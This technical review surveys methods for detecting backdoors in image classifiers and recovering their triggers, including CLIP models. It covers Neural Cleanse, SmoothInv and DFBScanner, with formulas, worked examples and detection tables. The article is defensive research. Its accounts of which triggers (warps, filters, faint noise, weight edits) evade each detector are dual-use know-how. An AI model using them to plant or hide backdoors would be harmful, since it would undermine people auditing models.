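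Wang and colleagues attribute the differences in trigger size to the number of classes. With more classes, an uninfected class needs a larger mask to make the model assign every picture to it, so a large planted trigger is still small by comparison. When many classes had backdoors, the comparison between classes failed, but the search still returned patterns that looked like the planted ones, so a person looking at them might have noticed the attack.

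A trigger that works on only one source class is harder to find, because no small pattern makes the model assign images from all the other classes to the target class. The defender can run a separate search for every pair of source and target classes, which takes 90 searches for ten classes and 1,806 for 43.

### Better-shaped patterns and shorter searches

The sum of the mask values is a crude measure of size. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, a mask of 0.05 everywhere sums to 51, about the same as an opaque patch of 7 by 7 pixels. The two get nearly the same penalty, even though the faint mask changes every pixel and looks nothing like a sticker.

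TABOR (Guo et al., 2019) adds penalties for patterns that are scattered or too large. It also checks that the model still classifies the object correctly when the area under the mask is blank, which rules out patterns that work by hiding the object. Finally, it checks that the model predicts the target class from the pattern alone.

Hu and co-workers used a topological prior, which penalizes a pattern for having many separate pieces. A sticker is one piece, while adversarial noise tends to consist of many specks. The penalty helps only if the attacker's trigger is compact. The clean-label attack that puts a copy of the patch in all four corners has a trigger in four pieces, so the penalty would bias the search against the complete trigger, though the search might still find one of the corner patches.

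Pixel-wise inversion, a 2022 method by Tao and co-workers, does not use a mask. According to *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026), it searches for a positive and a negative change at each pixel and measures a trigger's size by the number of pixels it changes. By that measure, the faint mask from the example has size 1,024 and the patch has size 49.

ABS raises the output of one neuron at a time and checks whether the score of one class jumps regardless of the input image. It then searches for a pattern that activates the neurons that cause such a jump, which is a much narrower task than searching for any pattern that produces a given label.

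ABS assumes that only a few neurons learn the trigger, and there is some evidence for this. When Wang and colleagues kept only the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that reacted most strongly to the trigger, the backdoor still worked. But in the traffic-sign model, they had to switch off close to 30% of that layer's neurons to disable the backdoor, so many other neurons could also carry the signal. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) attributes ABS's poor results on a set of competition models to this assumption.

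K-Arm reduces the number of classes that need a full search. It runs a few search steps for each class, then runs most of the remaining steps on the classes where the search is going well. It also picks some classes at random, so that it doesn't drop a class too soon just because its search started slowly. K-Arm keeps revising its choice of classes as it runs, whereas the early stopping in Neural Cleanse chooses them once.

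### Triggers that are not patches

All these methods look for a small change to the pixels, so they can miss a trigger that is a colour filter or a warp. Popovic and colleagues list detection rates for Neural Cleanse, most of them taken from an earlier paper. On CIFAR-10, it detected 90% of models with a patch trigger, 70% with a blended pattern and 13% with a filter. When the patch worked on only one source class, the rate was 7%.

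One solution is to look for the trigger in the network's features. A warp changes different pixels in every picture, but the network has to recognise the warp, so the features of warped pictures probably have something in common. FeatureRE puts the mask on the features and searches for a transformation of the picture that gives the masked features the same values for every picture.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, give a version of this idea with a fairly simple objective. Each clean picture x gets its own small change δ_x, and the search minimises the average of

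−log p_t(x + δ_x) + λ · ‖f(x + δ_x) − f(x) − μ‖²

where p_t is the probability of the suspected class and f(x) now stands for the features at some layer inside the network. The first term pushes the picture towards the suspected class. The second is small when all the pictures' features shift by the same amount μ. The search alternates between improving the changes δ_x by gradient steps and setting μ to the average shift. It stops once a large enough share of the pictures, for example 90%, have changed class.

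Suppose there are only two features and three pictures. If the features shift by (5, 0), (5, 1) and (5, −1), the average shift is (5, 0), and the typical distance from it is 0.8. Li and colleagues divide this distance by the length of the average shift, which gives 0.16. If the shifts are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (−3, 0), the average is (0, 1), the typical distance is 2.8 and the ratio is also 2.8. Both sets of changes may fool the classifier, but only the first looks like one trigger, while the second looks like three unrelated adversarial perturbations.

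Li and colleagues used ten clean pictures per class and tested a patch, a faint chessboard, a warp and a blended Hello Kitty as triggers. Their method recovers a shift in the features and a different pixel change for each picture, so an investigator who wants to see the attacker's pattern would still have to work out what those changes have in common.

UNICORN stays closer to the patch formula. It converts the picture into another form in which the trigger might look like a patch, applies a mask and a pattern there, and converts the result back. Li and colleagues object that the method needs two conversion networks for each suspected class. If the trigger works on only one source class, UNICORN may need two networks for every pair of source and target classes, or 180 for a ten-class model.

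A defender with clean pictures can observe the model's normal behaviour but has no example of the backdoor, so BTI-DBF first identifies the features that the model needs to classify clean pictures correctly. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that those features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. The method also doesn't need to search each class separately.

### Replacing the clean pictures

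A defender who downloads a model may have no suitable pictures for a support set. DeepInspect (2019) uses the image gradient to compute substitute pictures that the model assigns to each class. It then trains a generator on them to produce candidate triggers for any class the defender chooses. The substitutes don't have to look natural, but the search depends on how well they stand in for real pictures.

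CLIP-Inspector, which Jindal and colleagues published in April 2026, uses real pictures of unrelated things. They designed it for CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text for each class. A company can adapt CLIP to its own classes by training a small extra network that adjusts the texts, while the rest of the model stays fixed. In the paper's main attack, the backdoor is in this small network.

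For each suspected class, CLIP-Inspector searches for a single pattern δ that, when added to every picture, maximises the average gap between that class's score and the highest score of any other class. The pattern can change each pixel value by at most 4/255. CLIP-Inspector then compares success rates across classes, whereas Neural Cleanse holds the success rate at 99% and compares the sizes of the patterns. In CLIP-Inspector, a class stands out if it combines a high success rate with a low loss during the search.

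The support set was 1,000 unlabelled pictures that showed none of the suspected classes. Jindal and colleagues tested 40 backdoored models, covering four kinds of attack on ten datasets, and one clean model per dataset. Their method classified 47 of the 50 models correctly. It missed two backdoored models and wrongly flagged one clean model.

They also report the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. CLIP-Inspector reached 0.973, compared with 0.687 for pixel-wise inversion and 0.495 for Neural Cleanse, both adapted to CLIP. The comparison favors CLIP-Inspector because the older methods look for a few strongly changed pixels, while most of these triggers made faint changes across the picture. The main attack also used the same limit as CLIP-Inspector, 4/255.

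Jindal and colleagues also made the search easier by checking at most 50 classes per model and always including the true target. An auditor of a model with 1,000 classes would have to check all of them or risk missing the target. But their search takes less than an hour for 50 classes, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for pixel-wise inversion.

The pictures can be unrelated, but the search needs enough of them. The success rate of the recovered patterns dropped by 5% to 10% with 500 pictures and by 50% to 60% with 100. A search that starts from a single clean picture therefore needs another way to rule out patterns that work by accident.

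### Searching with queries alone

A defender with only query access has to estimate the image gradient. B3D does this by randomly changing the mask and the pattern and checking how the model's probabilities shift.

The two-pixel classifier, s = 7a + 6b − 5, shows why this works. Raising both pixels by 0.1 raises s by 1.3, or 13 per unit. Raising a and lowering b by 0.1 raises s by 0.1, or 1 per unit. The average of 13 and 1 is 7, the slope for a. For b, the second result gets a minus sign because b was lowered, and the average of 13 and −1 is 6. With thousands of pixels, a few dozen random changes give only a noisy estimate, but it may be good enough for a step in roughly the right direction.

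AEVA needs only the label that the model outputs. For each class, it estimates the adversarial perturbation that moves images into that class and checks the perturbation's largest values. If the class has a small patch trigger, the perturbation tends to concentrate on a few pixels, and its largest values are unusually high.

DeBackdoor searches for the trigger by simulated annealing, which doesn't use gradients. Popovic and colleagues start with a random trigger and change it slightly, for example by recolouring a pixel or moving the patch. They keep the change if the trigger works better. They also keep changes that make it worse, often at first and less often as the search goes on, so that the search doesn't get stuck with a mediocre trigger.

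The ASR is a poor guide for such small steps, because most of them don't change any picture's label. Popovic and colleagues therefore replace each picture's yes or no with

1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

where d is the probability of the target class minus the highest probability of any other class, and λ sets how sharply the value switches from 0 to 1. Take λ = 10. If the target has a probability of 0.30 and another class has 0.50, the value is 0.12. If a small change to the trigger moves these to 0.35 and 0.45, the value rises to 0.27, although the label is still the same. (Popovic and colleagues recommend λ = 0.6, but with probabilities the formula could then never exceed 0.65, and they report averages close to 1. The published formula may leave out some scaling.)

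The method needs only 32 clean pictures, but at 10,000 steps it makes at least 320,000 queries for each suspected class. This takes about a minute per class on the defender's own hardware, but an online service might well charge for the queries or block them.

Popovic and colleagues tested patches and blended patterns on models from a public competition. The AUROC was 1.0 in every group except the MNIST models with patches, where it was 0.9. Some of those patches covered as much as 10 by 10 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, enough to redraw the digit. Whenever the method got the target class wrong, its output was 8, presumably because other digits are easy to turn into an 8.

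To find a trigger that isn't a patch, the defender has to specify what kind of trigger to search for. For WaNet warps, Popovic and colleagues searched for the small grid of displacements that defines the warp. A 4-by-4 grid has 32 numbers, far fewer than an image has pixels, and 1,000 steps were enough. On CIFAR-10, the best warps they found averaged a success rate of 99.9% in backdoored models and 28.8% in clean ones. B3D did no better than chance on these models except on MNIST, and AEVA was close to chance throughout.

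They flag a model if any trigger succeeds more than 95% of the time, so they don't need to compare classes, and infecting several classes doesn't hide the backdoor. This threshold works well for WaNet. For LIRA, an attack that generates faint noise for each picture, the best triggers they found on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 75.0% of the time on average, compared with 15.8% in clean models. The success rates separate the two groups, with an AUROC of 1.0, but a defender using the 95% threshold would miss many of the backdoored models.

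Popovic and colleagues compare their method to antivirus software, which looks for known kinds of attack. Their method may miss a kind that nobody has described yet.

### Detection without a search

DFBScanner (May 2026), by Yu and colleagues, is the fastest recent detector. It builds on their account of the last layer, which explains how a network learns a trigger. It checks the weights for the traces this learning leaves, without looking for the trigger itself. For each class, it computes up to 62 statistics from the last layer, such as the average weight, the length of the weight vector and the constant b. It then compares the resulting profile with the average profile of clean models. If the two differ too much, it reports the class with the highest score as the target.

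Yu and colleagues compared it with other methods on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. The table gives the share of backdoored models each method detected and the share of clean models it wrongly flagged.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet | False alarms, all datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 100% | 52.78% | 54.16% | 69.64% | 13.81% |
| FeatureRE | 75% | 26.67% | 37.08% | 69.29% | 12.86% |
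| DFBScanner | 100% | 88.33% | 99.03% | 97.86% | 0.95% |

The reported overall detection rate for Neural Cleanse is 45.33%, but the rates for the four datasets imply an overall rate of 58.3%. Both are far below DFBScanner's 97.17%. More surprisingly, FeatureRE did worse than Neural Cleanse, although most of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs were the kind FeatureRE was designed to catch. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, DFBScanner detected about the same share of backdoored models, but its false alarm rate rose to 4.19%.

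DFBScanner takes about a millisecond per model, while Neural Cleanse took more than six minutes for a CIFAR-10 model. But Yu and colleagues first had to train 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose DFBScanner's statistics and thresholds, and the best version uses separate settings for each combination of network design and dataset. Someone with a single downloaded model would have to train or find such a collection. Even when DFBScanner is correct, it identifies only the target class, so an investigator would still have to search for the trigger to learn what it looks like.

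## Can the trigger be recovered from one clean image?

Someone with a suspicious model and one clean picture can sometimes find a working trigger that resembles the planted one. Sun and Kolter demonstrated this for small patches with SmoothInv, a trigger inversion method that follows the gradient of a smoothed model. The smoothed model averages the suspicious model's outputs over many noisy copies of the picture.

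### Why a plain search finds noise

With only one picture in the support set, any adversarial perturbation that works on that picture is a valid solution, and a plain gradient search tends to find one even if the model has a strong backdoor. Suppose the target's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a picture. The trigger is one pixel whose three colour values each have a weight of 1, and the other 150,525 values have weights of size 0.01. A gradient step changes each value in proportion to its weight, so it changes the trigger values 100 times as much as the others. Each value's contribution to the score is its weight times its change, so the contribution is proportional to the weight squared. The trigger adds 3 × 1² = 3 units, and all the other values together add 150,525 × 0.01², or about 15. About five sixths of the rise in the score therefore comes from faint noise all over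 the picture. In a real network, the noise that raises the score also differs from picture to picture, so much of it may have no effect on another picture.

A network that generates natural-looking pictures would avoid the noise, but Sun and Kolter point out that such a network has never seen the trigger and so wouldn't produce it. Chen et al. (2023) found this in practice in *Turning a Curse into a Blessing*, where the pictures they reconstructed with a pre-trained generator contained no backdoor, even when signals from a backdoored model guided the reconstruction.

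### Classifiers with clearer gradients

A classifier is adversarially robust if it stays accurate on pictures altered to fool it. If you repeatedly change a picture to raise one class's score in such a classifier, the picture starts to look like that class to a person. This property is called perceptually aligned gradients. An ordinary classifier lacks it, so the same procedure fools the classifier without making the picture resemble the class. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that smoothed networks also have this property.

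A likely reason is that faint noise has little effect on a robust classifier, so a search has to add something the classifier uses to recognise the class, such as a beak for a bird. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a related explanation called off-manifold robustness, which means that the classifier is less sensitive to changes that make a picture unrealistic than to changes that turn it into a different realistic picture. Aligned gradients also seem to lead to robustness, since Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers to have aligned gradients and found that this made them more robust.

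Sun and Kolter proposed using these gradients to find a backdoor. If the target class is "bird", a model trained on poisoned pictures treats the trigger as another bird feature, like a beak or feathers. If its gradients were aligned, using them to push an image towards "bird" should bring out either real bird features or the trigger. Limiting the total change to the image favours the trigger, much as the size penalty does in Neural Cleanse.

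Backdoored models aren't normally robust, though. The usual way to make a model robust is to train it on adversarial perturbations, which takes a lot of computation and might damage the backdoor.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier more robust without changing its weights. The smoothed classifier g adds random noise δ to a picture many times and returns the label that the original classifier f gives most often:

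g(x) = the class c for which P(f(x + δ) = c) is largest

The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. At σ = 0.25, it typically moves a pixel value by about a quarter of the range from black to white. Cohen and co-workers proved in 2019 that no perturbation below a certain size can change g's prediction. This size is larger when f classifies the noisy copies more reliably.

Proving this for one ImageNet picture takes around 10,000 noisy copies. Sun and Kolter only needed a useful gradient, so they took 40 copies and averaged the model's probabilities F instead of counting its answers:

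G(x) = (1/40) · [F(T(x + δ₁)) + … + F(T(x + δ₄₀))]

Here T is an optional step that removes noise from each copy before the model classifies it.

Averaging can help because it shrinks slopes that vary with the noise. Suppose the slope at one pixel is 3 or −3, depending on the noise, while the slope at the trigger pixel is 1 in every copy. With a single copy, the search would change the first pixel three times as much as the trigger. Averaged over 40 copies, the first pixel's slope is typically about 3/√40, or 0.5, in size, while the trigger's slope is still 1.

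An ordinary classifier does poorly on noisy pictures, so Sun and Kolter first used a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, for the step T. They then asked whether they needed the diffusion model, since the smoothed model has to respond to the trigger under noise but may not need to tell a dog from a truck. The table shows how smoothing affected Blind-P, the ImageNet model with a nine-pixel trigger.

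| Noise σ | Clean accuracy, no denoiser | ASR, no denoiser | Clean accuracy, with denoiser | ASR, with denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 69.26% | 99.29% | 69.26% | 99.29% |
| 0.12 | 33.4% | 99.8% | 66.1% | 99.4% |
| 0.25 | 2.8% | 94.9% | 63.1% | 87.7% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 40.1% | 57.7% | 1.7% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 4.7% | 47.1% | 0.1% |

Without the denoiser, the model misclassified almost all clean images at σ = 0.25, but the trigger still worked. With the denoiser, the model kept most of its accuracy, but the trigger stopped working at higher noise levels, perhaps because the denoiser removed it along with the noise.

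A high ASR after smoothing doesn't always mean that the trigger survived. On Blind-S, the model with a one-pixel trigger, the ASR without the denoiser rose to 97% at σ = 1, while clean accuracy fell to 0.1%. A 1,000-class model gets 0.1% accuracy if it gives every picture the same label, so the noise alone probably pushed nearly all pictures into the target class. The two-class model HTBA probably had the same problem, with an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 0% from σ = 0.25 upwards.

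### The search

To find a pattern p, Sun and Kolter start from the clean picture x and minimise

−log G_t(x + p), subject to ‖p‖ ≤ ε

where G_t is the smoothed model's probability for the suspected class and ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. There is no mask and no penalty to balance against the loss, because the fixed limit ε keeps the pattern small. With ε = 5, the search could turn eight black pixels white, or it could change every value in a 224-by-224 picture by about 0.013, which is hard to see.

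They use projected gradient descent, which moves p a fixed distance against the gradient of the loss at each step. If p is then longer than ε, the method shrinks all its values by the same factor to bring its length back to ε. For example, if p is (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 1, a step of 0.5 along the first value gives (1.1, 0.8), which has a length of 1.36. Dividing by 1.36 gives (0.81, 0.59), so the second value shrinks even though the step didn't change it. Over many steps, the values that the gradient steps consistently enlarge can therefore make up more of the allowed change.

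The search starts with p = 0 and takes 400 steps, each of length ε/20. It could reach the limit after 20 steps and use the remaining 380 to rearrange the pattern.

### Which class is the target?

The search has to target a particular class. Neural Cleanse picks the class with the smallest pattern, but SmoothInv sets the same limit on pattern size for every class, so Sun and Kolter instead add each pattern to other clean images and count how many the model assigns to the suspected class. They found that patterns for the target class worked on other images, while patterns for normal classes rarely did.

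In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) had already used a similar test without smoothing. They computed an adversarial perturbation for each picture in a set of small clothing pictures, then added each perturbation to every picture in the set. This changed the label 8% of the time in clean networks and 30% to 81% of the time in backdoored ones. The test also worked for two triggers that change pixels by different amounts in different pictures. One of them flips three pixels around their average values, so dark pixels become bright and bright ones become dark.

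Sun and Kolter report that their test identified the right class in all four of their models. This is limited evidence that the test can detect backdoors, because one model had only two classes and all four were backdoored. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the false alarm rate on clean models, and Sun and Kolter leave detection to future work.

The test also needs other clean pictures, because one picture is enough to run the search but not to check whether the result works on others. Unrelated pictures might be enough for this check, since Jindal and colleagues successfully used them for their whole search.

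Trying every class can take a long time. A plain gradient search took nine seconds on one graphics processor, but a search with the denoiser and ten noisy copies, a number Sun and Kolter later found was usually enough, took 340 seconds. At that rate, searching all the classes of a 1,000-class model would take almost four days for a single choice of noise level and size limit. The version without the denoiser is much quicker.

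### Results from a single picture

For their main comparison, Sun and Kolter assumed that the investigator knew the target class. They started from ten random clean pictures for each model. For each picture, they tried two size limits (5 and 10) with four noise levels and kept the pattern with the highest ASR of the eight. They gave the older methods a single picture as the support set. The table shows the average ASR of the patterns on the original, unsmoothed models.

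| Pattern | TrojAI | HTBA | Blind-P | Blind-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted trigger | 100% | 54% | 99.29% | 79.73% |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Topological prior | 28.4% | 22% | 0% | 4.39% |
| Pixel-wise inversion | 10.8% | 24% | 30.75% | 43.17% |
| Plain gradient search | 36% | 54% | 84.08% | 84.89% |
| SmoothInv with denoiser | 72% | 83.2% | 92.05% | 93.9% |
| SmoothInv without denoiser | 88% | 88.2% | 99.5% | 99.53% |

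The older methods were at a disadvantage with only one image, so a better comparison is the plain gradient search, which is the same search without smoothing. Smoothing without the denoiser raised the attack success rate by 52 percentage points on TrojAI and 34 on HTBA, but by about 15 on the two Blind models. Some of this gain may come from picking the best of eight results, as the plain search has no noise level to vary.

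Choosing the best of eight also requires clean pictures to measure the ASR on. An investigator who had only one picture would have to pick a noise level and a size limit some other way, and might get worse results than these.

On HTBA, the recovered patterns had an attack success rate of 88.2%, compared with 54% for the planted trigger, so recovering the trigger cannot fully explain their success. Because the model has only two classes, a pattern can also succeed by disrupting the features of the other class.

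As with Blind-S, the high ASR therefore doesn't show that the patterns resemble the planted trigger. Repairing the model with them wouldn't show this either. According to *Isolate Trigger* (2025), defenders who know the target class can reduce the ASR to below 30% by retraining the model with randomly generated images in place of the trigger.

### Do the patterns look like the planted triggers?

The recovered pictures are better evidence than the success rates. On TrojAI, every recovered picture had a concentrated area of green, the colour of the planted polygon. It appeared on the object in the foreground, where the attacker had put the polygon during training. On HTBA, the search produced small separate patches in colours that also appear in the planted square, such as red, green and blue. The positions of the patches varied between pictures, possibly because the attacker had placed the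 square at random.

On both Blind models, the pattern appeared in the top left corner, where the planted triggers were, and had white pixels that contrasted sharply with their neighbours. For Blind-P, Sun and Kolter also tried two photographs with uneven colours in that corner, an all-white picture, and an all-black picture. The pattern appeared in the top left every time, with an ASR of 82% and 75% for the photographs and 100% for both blank pictures.

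The pattern's position is quite convincing evidence. Sun and Kolter enlarged a corner of 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the picture, so a pattern would be unlikely to appear there by chance. A blank picture contains no information about where to put a trigger, so that information must have come from the model. An investigator looking for this kind of trigger may not need a real photograph to start from.

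The colours are less convincing, because the target class might contain a lot of green anyway and Sun and Kolter don't show what the same search produces on a clean model.

The search could change the picture by at most 10, which made an exact copy of the trigger impossible for two of the models. Measured in the same way as ε, the TrojAI polygon changes a picture by 47.5 on average and the HTBA square by 25.1, so the search could find only a faint or partial version of either. The nine-pixel trigger in Blind-P changes it by 3.1, which left room for the whole trigger and some extra noise.

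A pattern that perfectly reproduces the triggered picture may fail on other pictures, because SmoothInv adds the pattern to the picture, whereas a patch replaces the pixels underneath. Suppose a grey pixel in the planted patch has a value of 0.5 and the clean picture has 0.2 in that place, so the pattern must add 0.3. Adding 0.3 to another picture with 0.6 there gives 0.9 instead of 0.5. The problem is smaller for black and white triggers, because adding too much to a white pixel still leaves it white once the value is cut off at 1.

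Sun and Kolter judged the resemblance by eye and gave no numerical measure of it. Their comparison of the two versions of SmoothInv suggests that the pattern with the highest ASR isn't always the one that looks most like the planted trigger, so an investigator who selects by ASR alone may discard a closer match. The version without the denoiser had the higher ASR on all four models. But with the denoiser, the patterns on TrojAI appeared more often on the foreground object, and those on HTBA were more distinct.

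### Other models and other triggers

SmoothInv also worked on a backdoored CLIP model. The planted trigger was a 16-by-16 grid of black and white pixels and had an ASR of 99.99%. Sun and Kolter ran SmoothInv without the denoiser on ten clean images, one at a time. The recovered patterns had an average ASR of 73.16% at a size limit of 5 and 93.51% at a limit of 10. They showed strong colour contrasts in the upper left part of the image.

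One picture was enough here, while the CLIP search by Jindal and colleagues was much less successful with 100 pictures than with 1,000. Much of the difference probably comes from the triggers. Most of theirs were faint and spread over the whole picture, which makes them harder than a black and white grid to distinguish from adversarial noise.

In the first of two attempts to defeat their own method, Sun and Kolter also tested a trigger made of random noise. The trigger stopped working entirely once the denoiser had processed the picture. Without the denoiser, SmoothInv still found patterns with an average ASR of 64.84% at a size limit of 10. Raising the limit to 20 increased this to 91.24%, but an investigator wouldn't know in advance that they needed a larger limit.

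The second attempt was to train models so that the backdoor would be less effective under noise. This also weakened the attack itself, lowering the planted trigger's attack success rate (ASR) from 99.29% to 92.6% for the nine-pixel pattern and from 79.73% to 45.8% for the single pixel. SmoothInv still found patterns with an average ASR of 88.81% on the nine-pixel model. Both results are encouraging, but an attacker with more time might find a method that works better.

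The method has a clearer weakness with triggers that aren't patches. Sun and Kolter say it doesn't work for warps, colour filters or subtle changes that adapt to each picture. They think the size limit is probably why. A filter changes every pixel, so the total change is large even if the picture looks almost normal. A search with a limit of 10 would never reach it.

One solution is to limit the size of the transformation instead of the size of the change it causes. Huster and Ekwedike search for a small filter w, a grid of weights that combines each pixel with its neighbours, and add the result to the picture:

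x' = x + w * x

The star means that the same weights apply at every position. For example, if w has a single weight of 0.2 in the middle, every pixel becomes 20% brighter. In a 224-by-224 picture with all values at 0.5, this adds 0.1 everywhere and changes the picture by about 39 on SmoothInv's scale, nearly four times its higher limit. But the filter is a single small number, so a search over filters can find it easily. Huster and Ekwedike report that searching over filters significantly improved detection of models with Instagram-style triggers. The filter could in principle be combined with smoothing, but it still wouldn't describe a warp, which moves pixels by different amounts in different places.

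*InverTune* (2025) claims to reconstruct a wider range of triggers, including changes to the whole picture. It searches in CLIP's embedding space, the lists of numbers that CLIP uses to compare pictures with texts. But it still describes the trigger with a mask and a pattern, which can't exactly reproduce a sepia filter or a warp. For such triggers, it would produce a substitute that works in a similar way.

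### Earlier and later tests with very few pictures

Sun and Kolter write that nobody had previously shown that a trigger can be inverted from a single image, though some earlier work came close. In *Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed one detector that needs a single clean image per class and another that needs none.

The first detector computes two patterns for each suspected class. One must change the classifier's labels for all the pictures outside the class without changing the labels of those inside it, while the other only has to make the classifier assign one picture to the class. If the class is the attacker's target, both patterns should activate the backdoor and produce similar features inside the network. A normal class has no common shortcut, so the features should be less alike. The detector needs only ten pictures for CIFAR-10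 but would still need 1,000 for ImageNet.

The second detector can start from random noise and change it to increase the response of the network's neurons. In a CIFAR-10 model with a poisoning rate of 10%, this produced patterns that resembled the planted trigger, both from three ordinary pictures and from one of pure noise. Both detectors separated backdoored models from clean ones almost perfectly in these tests, each with an average AUROC of 0.99.

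In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) tested SmoothInv on a backdoor made by editing a model's weights, whose trigger isn't a patch. They used the version without the denoiser and a size limit of 10. Their 16 test cases covered two kinds of network and four image datasets, including blood cells and skin lesions. The recovered patterns also had a high attack success rate for classes other than the target, so SmoothInv couldn't reliably identify the target class.

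This doesn't contradict Sun and Kolter's results, since they claim success only for patches. But a defender doesn't know what kind of trigger to expect, and in this test the method produced convincing patterns for the wrong classes. Eggen and colleagues even gave the method a small advantage by starting from images of the class that the backdoor affects, while a real defender would have to try images from every class.

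The backdoor may explain some of the false alarms. It strengthens a difference that the clean model already uses to tell two classes apart, and in one case the trigger worked on 96% of pictures before anyone edited the weights. Other pairs of classes may have similar weaknesses that nobody planted.

The size limit may also have been too high. If the networks received CIFAR-10 pictures at their original 32 by 32 pixels, a limit of 10 would allow every value to change by 0.18. That is seven times the change it would allow in the 224-by-224 pictures that Sun and Kolter used, and it might be enough to make the networks assign a picture to almost any class.

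## What can be recovered from one image that carries the trigger?

A triggered image contains at least part of the trigger, but anyone who has one must still separate the trigger from the photograph. Suppose the attacker blended a pattern into the photograph at a strength of 0.3, and one pixel of the result is 0.59. The original pixel could have been 0.5 and the pattern 0.8, because 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59. The original could also have been 0.8 and the pattern 0.1, because 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the original was between about 0.41 and 0.84, and that pixel alone isn't enough to narrow the range.

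A second image with the same pattern can narrow the range of possible values. Suppose the same pixel is 0.05 in that image. The pattern can't be brighter than 0.17 there, because the result would then exceed 0.05 even if the original pixel were black. The original pixel in the first image must therefore have been between 0.77 and 0.84. An investigator with only one image needs other evidence. The model's outputs can show where the trigger is, and knowledge of what photographs normally look like can suggest what is underneath.

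Where the mask m is 1, the original pixel is lost. A value close to 1 is almost as bad, because removing the pattern means dividing by 1 − m. If m is 0.9, an error of 0.05 in the pattern becomes 0.45 in the restored pixel.

### Finding the region behind the label

If the trigger is a patch, the investigator can look for the part of the image that most affects the label. Two methods from 2020, SentiNet and Februus, do this with a technique called Grad-CAM. Inside the network, each feature has a coarse map of where in the picture it is active. Grad-CAM multiplies each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to that map. It then adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. Here is an example with two maps of four cells each:

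```
map 1 (slope 0.5)    map 2 (slope −0.2)    total
0   0                3   3                 0   0
0   4                0   0                 0   2
```

Only the bottom right cell supports the label, so the investigator should look there. The maps are often much coarser than the picture. If a 224-by-224 picture has a 7-by-7 map, each cell covers 1,024 pixels, over a hundred times the size of a nine-pixel trigger.

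SentiNet, by Chou and co-workers, cuts out the suspicious region and pastes it onto clean pictures. If the classifier gives them all the same label as the suspicious picture, the region may contain a trigger. SentiNet also fills the region with a meaningless pattern to check whether the labels change only because something covers the objects.

An investigator can run a similar test with query access alone. Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues do this with at most 30 clean pictures in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection* (2023). They paste the middle of the suspicious picture onto each clean one, at 16 sizes, and count how often the classifier then gives the clean picture the suspicious picture's label. They also paste the middle of each clean picture onto the suspicious one. If the suspicious picture has a trigger in the corner, it keeps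 its label even when the pasted patch covers the object.

To detect triggers that cover the whole picture, Fu and colleagues add random noise at 16 strengths. With WaNet, an attack that slightly warps a picture, the labels of clean pictures change more and more often as the noise increases. The labels of warped pictures also change at first, but then become more stable again. Together, these tests take about 1,440 queries, far fewer than the black-box search by Popovic and colleagues. But they only show whether a picture carries a trigger, and don't recover the trigger or the original picture.

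Februus, by Doan and co-workers, tries to restore the picture by removing the region that Grad-CAM finds and filling the hole with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network trained to produce natural-looking pictures. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tested Februus on ten triggered ImageNet pictures for each of several attacks. The model classified all ten repainted pictures correctly when the trigger was a small corner patch, but none when it was an Instagram filter. This is as expected, since the filter changes the whole picture and Februus repaints only one region.

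Even for the patch, the region Februus cut out was an imperfect copy of the trigger. When Cheng and colleagues put it on other images, its attack success rate was 63%, while the planted triggers in the ImageNet models all exceeded 97%. A method can therefore remove enough of a trigger to correct the label without recovering all of it.

### The smallest part that keeps the output

Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of a picture that still gives the same output. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, compute a mask m that minimises

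‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖₁ + α · |m| + β · TV(m), where x_m = m · x + (1 − m) · δ.

Here f(x) is the model's class scores or its features, and x_m is the picture with everything outside the mask painted over in a random colour δ. A mask value of 1 now means the method keeps the pixel. The first term adds up the differences between the outputs for x and x_m, so it is small if the model responds similarly to both. The size penalty |m| removes every pixel that isn't needed to keep the outputs similar. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours connected areas over scattered specks.

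The colour δ changes at each of the 100 steps. If δ were always black, replacing a black pixel with it would leave the image unchanged, so the method couldn't detect whether that pixel matters. In a test with δ fixed to black, the mask kept only the white pixels of a black-and-white trigger.

The mask typically covers much of the object in a clean picture, whereas it covers the important part of the trigger in a picture with a small patch or a few altered pixels. Huang and colleagues also tried eight attacks that alter the whole picture. The masks were still small, and their scattered pixels had little to do with the object.

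They then tested whether the rest of the trigger was necessary. In the poisoned training pictures, they kept the trigger only where the mask was above 0.05 and restored the clean pixels everywhere else. This reduced the eight full-picture triggers to about 40% of the picture. Models trained on these pictures responded to the full trigger about as reliably as before, and slightly more reliably for three of the attacks.

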